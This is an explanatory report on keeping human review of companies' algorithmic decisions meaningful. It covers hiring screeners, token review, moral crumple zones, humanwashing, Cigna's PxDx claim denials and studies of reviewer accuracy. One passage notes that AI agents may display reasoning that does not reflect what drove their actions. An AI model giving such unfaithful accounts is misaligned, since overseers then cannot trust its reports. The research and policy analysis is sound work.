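# Keeping human participation meaningful when companies delegate decisions to algorithms: the roles of regulators, ethicists and civil society

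## What does it mean for a person to take part in an algorithmic decision?

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make choices about people, or to influence the people who make those choices. Companies use it to screen job applicants, set credit terms, judge insurance claims and discipline workers. Some of the software applies rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the newer software learns patterns from past cases and uses them to give each new case a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The company that uses such a system is its deployer, as distinct from the developer that built it. Deployers often say that a person makes the final decision. Regulators, ethicists and civil society groups disagree about how much that assurance means, partly because it can describe both a manager who reads every file and one who presses a button several times a minute.

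Hiring is a common case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, took evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026) and saw many examples of automation in their hiring. Employers automate in large part to cope with the volume of applications. In *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO said automation helps them handle applications quickly and consistently but also carries risks for candidates.

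Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives 2,000 applications. It has bought a tool that compares each application with the job requirements and marks it red, amber or green. Green applicants go through to interview, amber ones wait in reserve, and red ones receive a rejection after a hiring manager confirms it. If the tool marks 1,200 applications red, the hiring manager would need forty hours to read them at two minutes each.

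### Who takes part, and when

The hiring manager is the human reviewer, the person in the deployer's organisation who checks, approves or changes the algorithm's output. She is the most visible participant, but others made choices long before she became involved. The developer's engineers chose the data used to train the tool, and somebody at the employer set the score that separates amber from red. Changing that threshold by a few points may affect more rejections than she will ever overturn.

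The applicants are the affected persons, the people the employer makes decisions about. They supply the data, but they take part in a fuller sense only if they know that a tool scored them and have somewhere to challenge the decision. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a British government science adviser writing in a personal capacity, argues that notice, reasons, challenge and redress belong in the same system as technical monitoring, because the operator is only one of the humans whose agency is at stake. The public also takes part, mostly indirectly, through the legislators and regulators who decide what such tools may do.

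*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) separates oversight at design time, run time and inspection time. Before launch, the employer can try the tool on old applications and decline to use it. While it runs, the hiring manager can hold back a rejection. Afterwards, an auditor can compare rejection rates between groups, or an applicant can ask for a second look. The stage strongly affects what a person can notice. A hiring manager who reads one file at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool marks down a whole group of people, while an auditor can see this only after the rejections have gone out.

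For that reason, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight among several people. In their example, which is close to this one, a system transcribes recorded job interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager checks whether the score is usable for each individual, a technician monitors performance and fairness measures across groups, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems amount to unfairness. Writing down the roles exposed a weakness in the plan, because two people formally had the duty to oversee and each could leave it to the other.

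### Four arrangements

An employer can use the same tool in quite different ways. Under decision support, the hiring manager reads the applications, treats the colours as one piece of information among others, and decides. With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect, as with the employer's rejections in the example. That definition is met even if the person clicks to approve without thinking.

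Under supervision with power to intervene, the tool's decisions take effect unless a person stops them. The tool sends out rejections at six every evening, and a manager who watches the queue can pull one out or halt the batch. Engineers often call this a human on the loop. Under review on request, the rejections go out and a person reviews a case only if the applicant asks.

An employer can drift from one arrangement to another without changing the software. If a manager starts by reading every application and ends up following the colours, decision support has become approval. Writers also use the terms for these arrangements loosely. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), for instance, defines a human in the loop as any individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, which would include some of the supervisors just described.

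### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose classifying a person's involvement by its causal role in the decision rather than by whether she is "in" or "on" the loop. Her involvement is constitutive if no decision would be made unless she acted. It is corrective if the decision would be made without her, but she can prevent or change it.

An approval system and a timed veto can look almost identical on a screen. The first has a button labelled "confirm rejection", and the second has one labelled "stop rejection" with a countdown beside it. Baum and Laux think the two differ in kind, although an established scale of automation levels puts them on neighbouring steps. The example supports their view, because if the hiring manager falls ill, 1,200 people hear nothing under the approval system but get a rejection under the veto system.

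The answer depends on which steps count as part of the process. The hiring manager can block the tool's rejections but plays no part in choosing the applicants it marks green. Nobody can block an unsuitable applicant whom the tool marks green, and that applicant takes an interview place that somebody marked red might have had.

Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. Someone can watch the queue and step in before a rejection takes effect, or go through the logs each week and adjust the tool for future applicants. Someone can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the tool to count a career break against anyone, and revise them with experience. Of these people, only the one watching the queue can save a particular applicant from rejection. Review on request fits the scheme less neatly because it reopens a single decision that has already taken effect, but it is still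 essentially corrective because the reviewer had no part in the original decision.

According to Baum and Laux, requiring a human to approve each decision (a gate) does not protect people better than giving a human the power to stop the system (a switch). They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, and is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks the system creates. Being necessary to the process does not make someone an overseer in this sense. A hiring manager who confirms every application the tool marks red, because the queue must be empty by Friday, is needed for each rejection but oversees none of them. Her approvals are token review, also called rubber-stamping, which means accepting the output without real consideration. A colleague whose approval nobody needs, but who knows the tool's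 weak spots, samples the queue and can stop it, gives applicants more protection. This is true even in a week when she stops nothing, because she would have stopped a bad batch.

The same person can hold both roles, and in a small firm she may have to. She then checks a process that she takes part in. Baum and Laux expect this to lead to conflicts of interest and to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. They suggest adding an independent check higher up, on patterns or on legal compliance, or designing the software to show the reviewer where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark, though they concede that neither measure removes the tension.

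### Testing the person

Human involvement in an algorithmic decision is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and actually considers the case. Laws word this requirement in various ways. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which treats "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms in this context, defines it more precisely. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

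Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The hiring manager can have it without being able to rebuild the tool. For a similar tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough that the overseer can disregard the output and report problems to the supplier. But the option has to be real. They call an option that only seems to work a "pseudo-option", for example because the stop button is broken or because nobody in the workplace takes the person's actions into account. If the hiring manager clicks "keep" and the applicant goes on a list that nobody opens, she has a pseudo-option. If keeping the applicant only leads to an awkward conversation with her boss, the option is unattractive but real.

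Epistemic access means that the manager knows enough about what the tool is doing, where it goes wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow. She can be unsure of a good deal and still know enough, but a red label on its own falls well short. In the case that Gaube and colleagues describe, poor sound causes errors in an interview transcript, more so when English is not the applicant's first language, and those errors can lower the score. A manager who knows this and gets a warning about sound quality has grounds to distrust a low score, which the score alone would not give her. Some of her knowledge must also come from outside the tool. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in a September 2026 report that Crick discusses, wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

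Self-control means that she can choose a course of action and carry it through. She can lose it through severe lack of sleep, or because a task is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Faas and colleagues asked four small groups of people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, split evenly between two exercises, or about fifteen seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops are weak evidence about accuracy, because they were small and designed to study how people experience such work and what would help. But checking 82 answers is much less work than reviewing 1,200 applications.

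To have fitting intentions, the hiring manager must want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues mention the obvious failure, a racist overseer who overrules a fair system, and a more ordinary one that closely matches her situation. Her employer asks her to guard against unfairness and also to invite only the best candidates. If she can remedy an unfair score only by inviting extra people who look weaker on paper, these duties conflict, and she has a reason to leave the red label alone.

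Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A hiring manager who lacked the information or the power to prevent a wrong rejection is therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent it, even if she signed the approval. They warn against reading this as a theory of legal liability. The conditions come in degrees, and the same manager may satisfy them all at the twentieth application but not at the nine-hundredth. Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in any given setting, so their conditions are more useful for finding what a review lacks than for certifying that it is adequate.

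### Testing the whole arrangement

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start with autonomous weapons and examine people and machines together instead of focusing on the final human operator. They give little weight to a person's mere presence in the loop, since that person's whole task might be to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people control an action when the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this theory they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control over machines, tracking and tracing.

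Tracking requires the behaviour of the system, including its human operators, to vary with the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. Good results are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The hiring tool could have a similar flaw if it scores recorded interviews. If an applicant rated red would not have been red with a better microphone, the tool is tracking sound quality, whereas the employer's reason for rejecting people is that they can't do the job. A hiring manager who spots and corrects the error restores tracking for the system as a whole, at least among applicants rated red.

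Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The hiring example can fail this test even when everyone means well, because no one meets both conditions. The developer's engineers know that the tool works badly with some accents, but they regard rejections as the customer's business. The hiring manager accepts that the rejections are her responsibility, but she thinks the tool is better than it is.

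On this account, a system can be under meaningful control with nobody at the point of decision, if someone earlier in the process understood it and answers for it, while a system with a reviewer at every step can still lack such control. Meaningful control also does not guarantee ethical conduct, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge. An employer that wants to keep out older applicants, and knowingly buys a tool that does so, may satisfy both conditions. Tracking does not settle whose reasons count, either. The employer wants a quick shortlist and the applicant wants a fair reading, and choosing between them requires a value judgement that inspecting the software cannot provide.

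### What the person is there to do

Whether the hiring manager is suited to the role depends on what that role is. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles that policymakers might intend a person to play in an algorithmic decision. Some of these roles are disreputable, and one person often fills several.

| Role | What the hiring manager would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong scores, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias |
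| Resilience | Take over or shut the process down when the tool fails |
| Justificatory | Give applicants reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Show applicants the respect of dealing with a person |
| Accountability | Carry the responsibility, deservedly or as a scapegoat |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the employer has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
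| Interface | Pass information between applicants and the tool |

The powers a person needs depend on her role. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result. To justify a rejection, she needs to understand how the tool reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. To take the blame, she only has to be present. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify which role they want. They also complain that professionals defending their jobs tend to talk about error correction, which makes it hard to discuss whether better software would correct the errors more cheaply.

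A hiring manager who is good at explaining bad news may justify decisions to applicants very well without ever noticing that the tool mishears certain accents. A technician who would notice the problem within a week may be very bad at talking to rejected applicants on the phone, and may have no authority to reinstate them.

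## How do people end up formally involved but powerless?

Suppose the hiring manager has two working days, or 16 hours, for the 2,000 applications. That gives her about 29 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She is unlikely to spread the time evenly, because she also has to choose whom to interview. If she gives the 100 highest-scoring applications five minutes each, she uses 500 of her 960 minutes and has about 15 seconds for each of the other 1,900.

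A hiring manager who has 15 seconds for each application can read a name, a current job and the screening tool's coloured label. To overturn a red label, she has to find something the tool missed, such as a foreign qualification or a job title that means something different in another industry, and she will rarely find it that fast. She is still allowed to overturn the label, and her employer can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a manager confirmed the decision.

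*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", where the organisation keeps the appearance of control but the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. Reviewers need the organisation's protection as well as the information, time, competence and authority already mentioned. The organisation can remove any of these without changing the reviewer's job description.

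### What the reviewer loses

People who have to review too many decisions don't have time to think about each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which a system produces more than its overseers can examine. Repeated requests for approval also wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex, and this can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it. The problem is worse with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little or no human input at each step and may ask for permission many times in one task. Excessive volume is the easiest of these problems to fix, since the employer could hire more reviewers.

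Extra time doesn't help a reviewer who sees only the score. A hiring manager shown only a red label can either follow it or guess. She needs the application itself, and an explanation from the tool is a weaker substitute, at least when the tool is an AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the reasoning agents display may not reflect what drove their actions.

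Some organisations make it harder to reject an algorithm's recommendation than to accept it. One public-sector example is IPIC, a UK Home Office tool that recommends immigration actions, including deportations. The campaign group Privacy International examined the training materials and found that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the Home Office replied that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think inappropriate and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. Both accounts can be true, because rejecting a recommendation can take extra work even when there are no targets.

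Even a little extra work matters when time is short. If the hiring manager had to spend three minutes justifying each override, every rejected applicant she reinstated would use up the time for six others. An employer can reasonably want explanations, since overrides can be arbitrary or prejudiced too. But it could ask for a reason whether she accepts or overrides the algorithm's recommendation, or check a sample of both kinds of decision.

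The hiring manager also gives her closest attention to the wrong applications, if her purpose is to protect people from unfair rejection. Five minutes with a high-scoring application may show that the tool overrated that applicant, but not that it underrated someone else. Experience won't correct this, because she sees how the people she hires perform but doesn't find out how well the applicants she wrongly rejected would have done. After a year of interviewing high scorers who are mostly suitable, she will probably trust the tool more, even though those interviews are no evidence that its rejections were right.

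People lose skill more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. They report that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Newcomers may be worse off because they never learn to do the task unaided. Most of this evidence comes from fields such as aviation, programming and writing, so judgement about job applicants may not decay at the same rate. But a manager who has spent three years confirming labels has had little practice at reading a whole pile of applications.

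Other people's earlier choices can leave a reviewer with little to decide. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, whose airline had used an algorithm to sell more tickets than it had seats. Airport staff gave the two free seats to the first two people on the waiting list, regardless of anyone's circumstances. The staff were present and probably sympathetic, but the airline had settled the matter when it chose how far to overbook and how to rank the list. The employer in the hiring example similarly narrows the reviewer's choices when it buys a tool, accepts the supplier's idea of a good match and fixes the number of interviews.

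Giving reviewers more time per case doesn't solve this either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that services loans and proposes freezing customers' accounts, with a person who reviews 300 proposals a day. Over an eight-hour day, that allows 96 seconds for each, more than three times what the hiring manager has. But the error occurs earlier, when the agent bases its plan on a characteristic it has inferred about the customer, and it needs to be corrected there rather than by the reviewer at the end.

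### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Several of these mechanisms appear together at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal records and interviews with former staff. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to the records, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

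Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software compares the codes on incoming claims with the company's list of diagnoses that justify paying for each test or treatment. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, called a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna sent each director a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, and one director had rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

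Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, openly explained the economics. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them, until PxDx made them cheap to refuse. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test for which it had been paying every claim without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. In another document, it predicted that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial.

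Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna said the test wasn't medically necessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was how he would have found one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor's letter referred to the records, so looking beyond the codes was not enough to produce a sensible decision.

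Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as code-matching software rather than AI or an algorithm, and said it used the software for about 50 low-cost procedures, after patients had received treatment. On a longer page of replies, Cigna added that it automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims that went through the process, that doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that its medical directors had no incentive to deny claims. The 94 per cent figure is evidence against the charge that Cigna built the system only to refuse payment, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone looked at the other 6 per cent.

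Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the PxDx software. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading of the plans, as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He wrote that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to go forward, dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits, and removed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not handled their claims. He was deciding whether the complaint stated a plausible case, and made no finding about what the doctors had done.

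In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors approved a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026. One more plaintiff left the case that month under the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two to represent the proposed class. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked for a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class certification, with written argument on it running until March 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

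Cigna sent letters signed by a doctor, under plans that promised a doctor's decision. Its best argument is that some coverage rules are mechanical. If a plan pays for a chemical peel only with certain diagnoses, a doctor who studies the file for ten minutes may reach the same answer as the software. But an insurer that believes this could say that software applies the rule and invite corrections.

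### The moral crumple zone

A signature also determines who looks responsible when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator, who had little control over an automated system, takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. Elish stresses that this can be accidental or intentional.

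Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that blame only them.

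Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones to appear mainly right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has looked far beyond the person at the controls. She is writing about public blame and does not address legal liability.

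Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how people assign responsibility in a setting closer to corporate decisions. In four experiments, a total of about 1,800 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful error with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, the other was either a human or an AI system, and nothing in the story showed who was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves.

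Nyilasy and colleagues trace the effect to perceived autonomy, because people saw the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to decide. A reviewer with 15 seconds and a red label may have little of that freedom. The cases were imagined, and a court or an employer with the full records might judge differently. But an applicant who learns that a manager confirmed her rejection usually has no records, and will probably assume the manager was free to decide.

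### Humanwashing

Companies can also benefit from that assumption before anything goes wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. They use "humanwashing" to mean language that mentions a human to present a system in the best possible light, without disclosing what the human does or fails to do.

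Wilson and colleagues object partly to the word "loop". In control engineering, it described a circuit in which a sensor sent information to a controller, the controller sent instructions back to the machine, and a person could steer. A decision about a job applicant has no such circuit, because nothing comes back after the rejection goes out. The researchers think the phrase "in the loop" also borrows from everyday speech, where keeping a colleague in the loop means telling them things without expecting them to act. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that people have control when it has given them only information, or not even that.

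They suggest asking, whenever someone claims that a decision system has a human in the loop, what effect the human has and whether any work supports the claim. If the human has no evident effect, they conclude, the claim is likely to be humanwashing. These are good questions to put to a supplier, but the conclusion needs care, since even a capable supervisor changes nothing when there is nothing to correct. To tell her apart from a nominal supervisor, somebody has to find out what she would have done with a bad case. The paper is an argument about language, not a survey of companies, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

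### Why a deployer might prefer token review

Thorough human review is expensive. Muney said that having doctors examine each PxDx denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors. If the hiring manager read all the red applications properly, she would spend most of her time confirming correct rejections. The company would pay for that time immediately, while applicants would receive most of the benefit.

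Token review may also reduce legal duties. Some protections in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues point to the resulting temptation to say only that a system includes a human. They make the same point about a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

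According to Guillaud, Aloisi adds that a named overseer suits auditors, because marking a human as present or absent on a checklist is much easier than establishing that a system does not discriminate. A compliance department can favor naming an overseer for this reason without intending to deceive anyone.

Token review protects companies from liability less reliably than it seems to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that under the GDPR the organisation remains accountable however many approvals its reviewer gives, and that hurried approvals are evidence that the oversight failed. The case against Cigna came to centre on its batch signatures. A deployer that relies on such signatures is assuming that nobody outside will see how long each one took.

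### Pretence and decay

Some human review is token from the start. Muney told ProPublica that PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". If he is right, the process never included a real review that could have weakened over time. Cigna maintains that its doctors did review the claims, and no court has yet decided the point.

In other cases, the human review is real at first. In the first year, for example, the hiring manager might read all the red applications and rescue one in twenty. The supplier then improves the tool, and she rescues one in fifty. Her director notices that she spends a week changing 24 decisions and asks whether two days would do. She starts to skim and so finds fewer mistakes, which seems to prove the director right. Everyone has acted reasonably on the figures they had, but the override rate, the share of the tool's outputs that she changes,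 has fallen both because the tool improved and because she is checking less carefully.

Spatola (2026) describes the psychology behind this kind of decline in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. In his research, people who received direct answers rather than help deliberating relied on the system more over time, and they were worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong guidance. Productivity targets and approving managers add to the effect by making it sensible for employees to defer to the system. Spatola writes about government agencies, but companies set productivity targets too.

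How to fix a powerless review depends on whether it was designed that way or became so over time, though the difference doesn't matter to the rejected applicant. An employer whose review has decayed may welcome hearing about it, and can restore the manager's hours, rotate her off the task or have her practice reading applications without the labels. An employer that wanted only a signature will see these changes as an unwanted expense. What management measured can help outsiders tell which kind of employer they are dealing with. Cigna, for example, counted how many claims each doctor cleared, but a company that wanted its reviewers to catch mistakes would also count the mistakes they missed.

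Decay can become pretence even if the work stays the same. For example, the hiring manager might tell her director that she no longer reads the red applications. The director might then thank her, leave the two days as they are, and keep the sentence on the careers page promising that a person makes every decision.

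## How well do human reviewers catch an algorithm's mistakes?

A hiring manager can miss a screening tool's mistakes even when she has plenty of time, the full application and her director's backing. Researchers study this by giving people a mix of right and wrong recommendations and recording which ones they follow. They have to count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the right ones that they overturn.

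### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. The hiring manager who reviews them catches 30 per cent of the errors, or 15, which leaves 35. She also overturns 5 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which creates about 48 new errors. Her review therefore raises the total from 50 errors to about 83.

More generally, let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. Per decision, she removes d·e errors on average and adds f·(1−e). Review therefore reduces errors only if

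d·e > f·(1−e)

In the example, d·e is 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.015, and dividing that by 0.95 gives a limit for f of about 1.6 per cent. The hiring manager can wrongly overturn about 15 of the 950 correct decisions before she does more harm than good. This means more than half of her overrides have to be right. She makes about 63 overrides and 15 of them are right, yet an override rate of 6 per cent might well reassure an auditor who didn't look at the individual cases.

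The limit tightens as the tool improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. For a reviewer who always catches 30 per cent of the errors, it moves like this:

| Tool's error rate | Share of correct outputs she can overturn before errors rise |
|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision and treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If all 1,000 decisions are rejections, a suitable applicant loses the chance of a job when the hiring manager misses an error, while the employer holds an unnecessary interview when the manager wrongly overturns a rejection. Anyone who thinks the first mistake is more than about three times as bad as the second should keep the hiring manager, even if f is 5 per cent.

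### People with tools, and tools alone

An early experiment looked at a public-sector decision, whether a US court should release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a risk score from the records of real defendants whose later conduct they knew. They recruited 554 members of the public online to estimate the chance that each of 25 defendants would be arrested again or miss a court date. A control group didn't see the score. The participants who saw it still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and those who were more confident tended to perform worse.

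The score also influenced participants' estimates differently depending on the defendant's race. The score did not use race, but participants could see it in the defendant's profile. When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, its upward influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were 36.4 per cent more likely to give an estimate above the score when the defendant was Black.

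Later experiments showed that people don't always make a tool worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared each combination of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. So the tools usually helped the people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would on average have done better to use the stronger of the two alone.

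For review, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Both results appear in one of the pooled papers, which used the same set-up for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the machine. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. AI systems have improved a great deal since mid-2023, so more reviewers are now probably less accurate than the AI they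 check.

A recent experiment with specialists fits that pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer with supporting citations from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature, and could change their own answer. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

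That is a large improvement, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, so d was about 34 per cent. They gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, so f was about 10 per cent, above the break-even limit of just under 5 per cent. Their final answers contained 128 errors, compared with 92 if they had accepted every CORA answer. These were exam-style questions with one correct answer and no patient present, so the physicians could not use much of what they would notice in a clinic.

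### Whether experts notice

People with years of training still follow bad advice, though how often varies widely between studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one of the starkest results, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were then wrong more often than right.

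Pathologists did better in two other studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. In 38 cases, or 7 per cent of all assessments, the change replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results, which cover only wrong suggestions, because the 560 assessments include many in which the advice was right or matched what the expert already thought.

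*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging trial, in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a working AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120, or one in ten, the pathologists adopted its error and became less accurate. The radiologists faced fake advice that was wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, while the lung model was wrong in about 2 per cent. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these trials which difference protected the pathologists. The trials do show that professionals don't accept everything a machine tells them.

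### When the mistake is discrimination

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, since it may not show in any single file.

In the University of Washington experiment *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. One candidate was plainly unqualified, and the other four were about equally good. Two of those four were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so they could control its bias, and analysed 1,526 of the participants' choices.

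Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the tool had a moderate bias, based mostly on the behaviour of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it recommended candidates from only one group, participants favoured that group up to 90 per cent of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them in some conditions.

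The 90 per cent figure is less striking than it first appears, because participants choosing three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. Anyone who accepted both recommended candidates therefore counted as favouring their group. The four were also equally good, so the CVs gave no reason to reject the recommendation. Using it to break a tie is not automation bias in the strict sense, because nobody is ignoring better evidence. But real shortlists contain many near-ties, and in this study ties were enough to carry the tool's bias into the choices of people who had shown no such preference without it.

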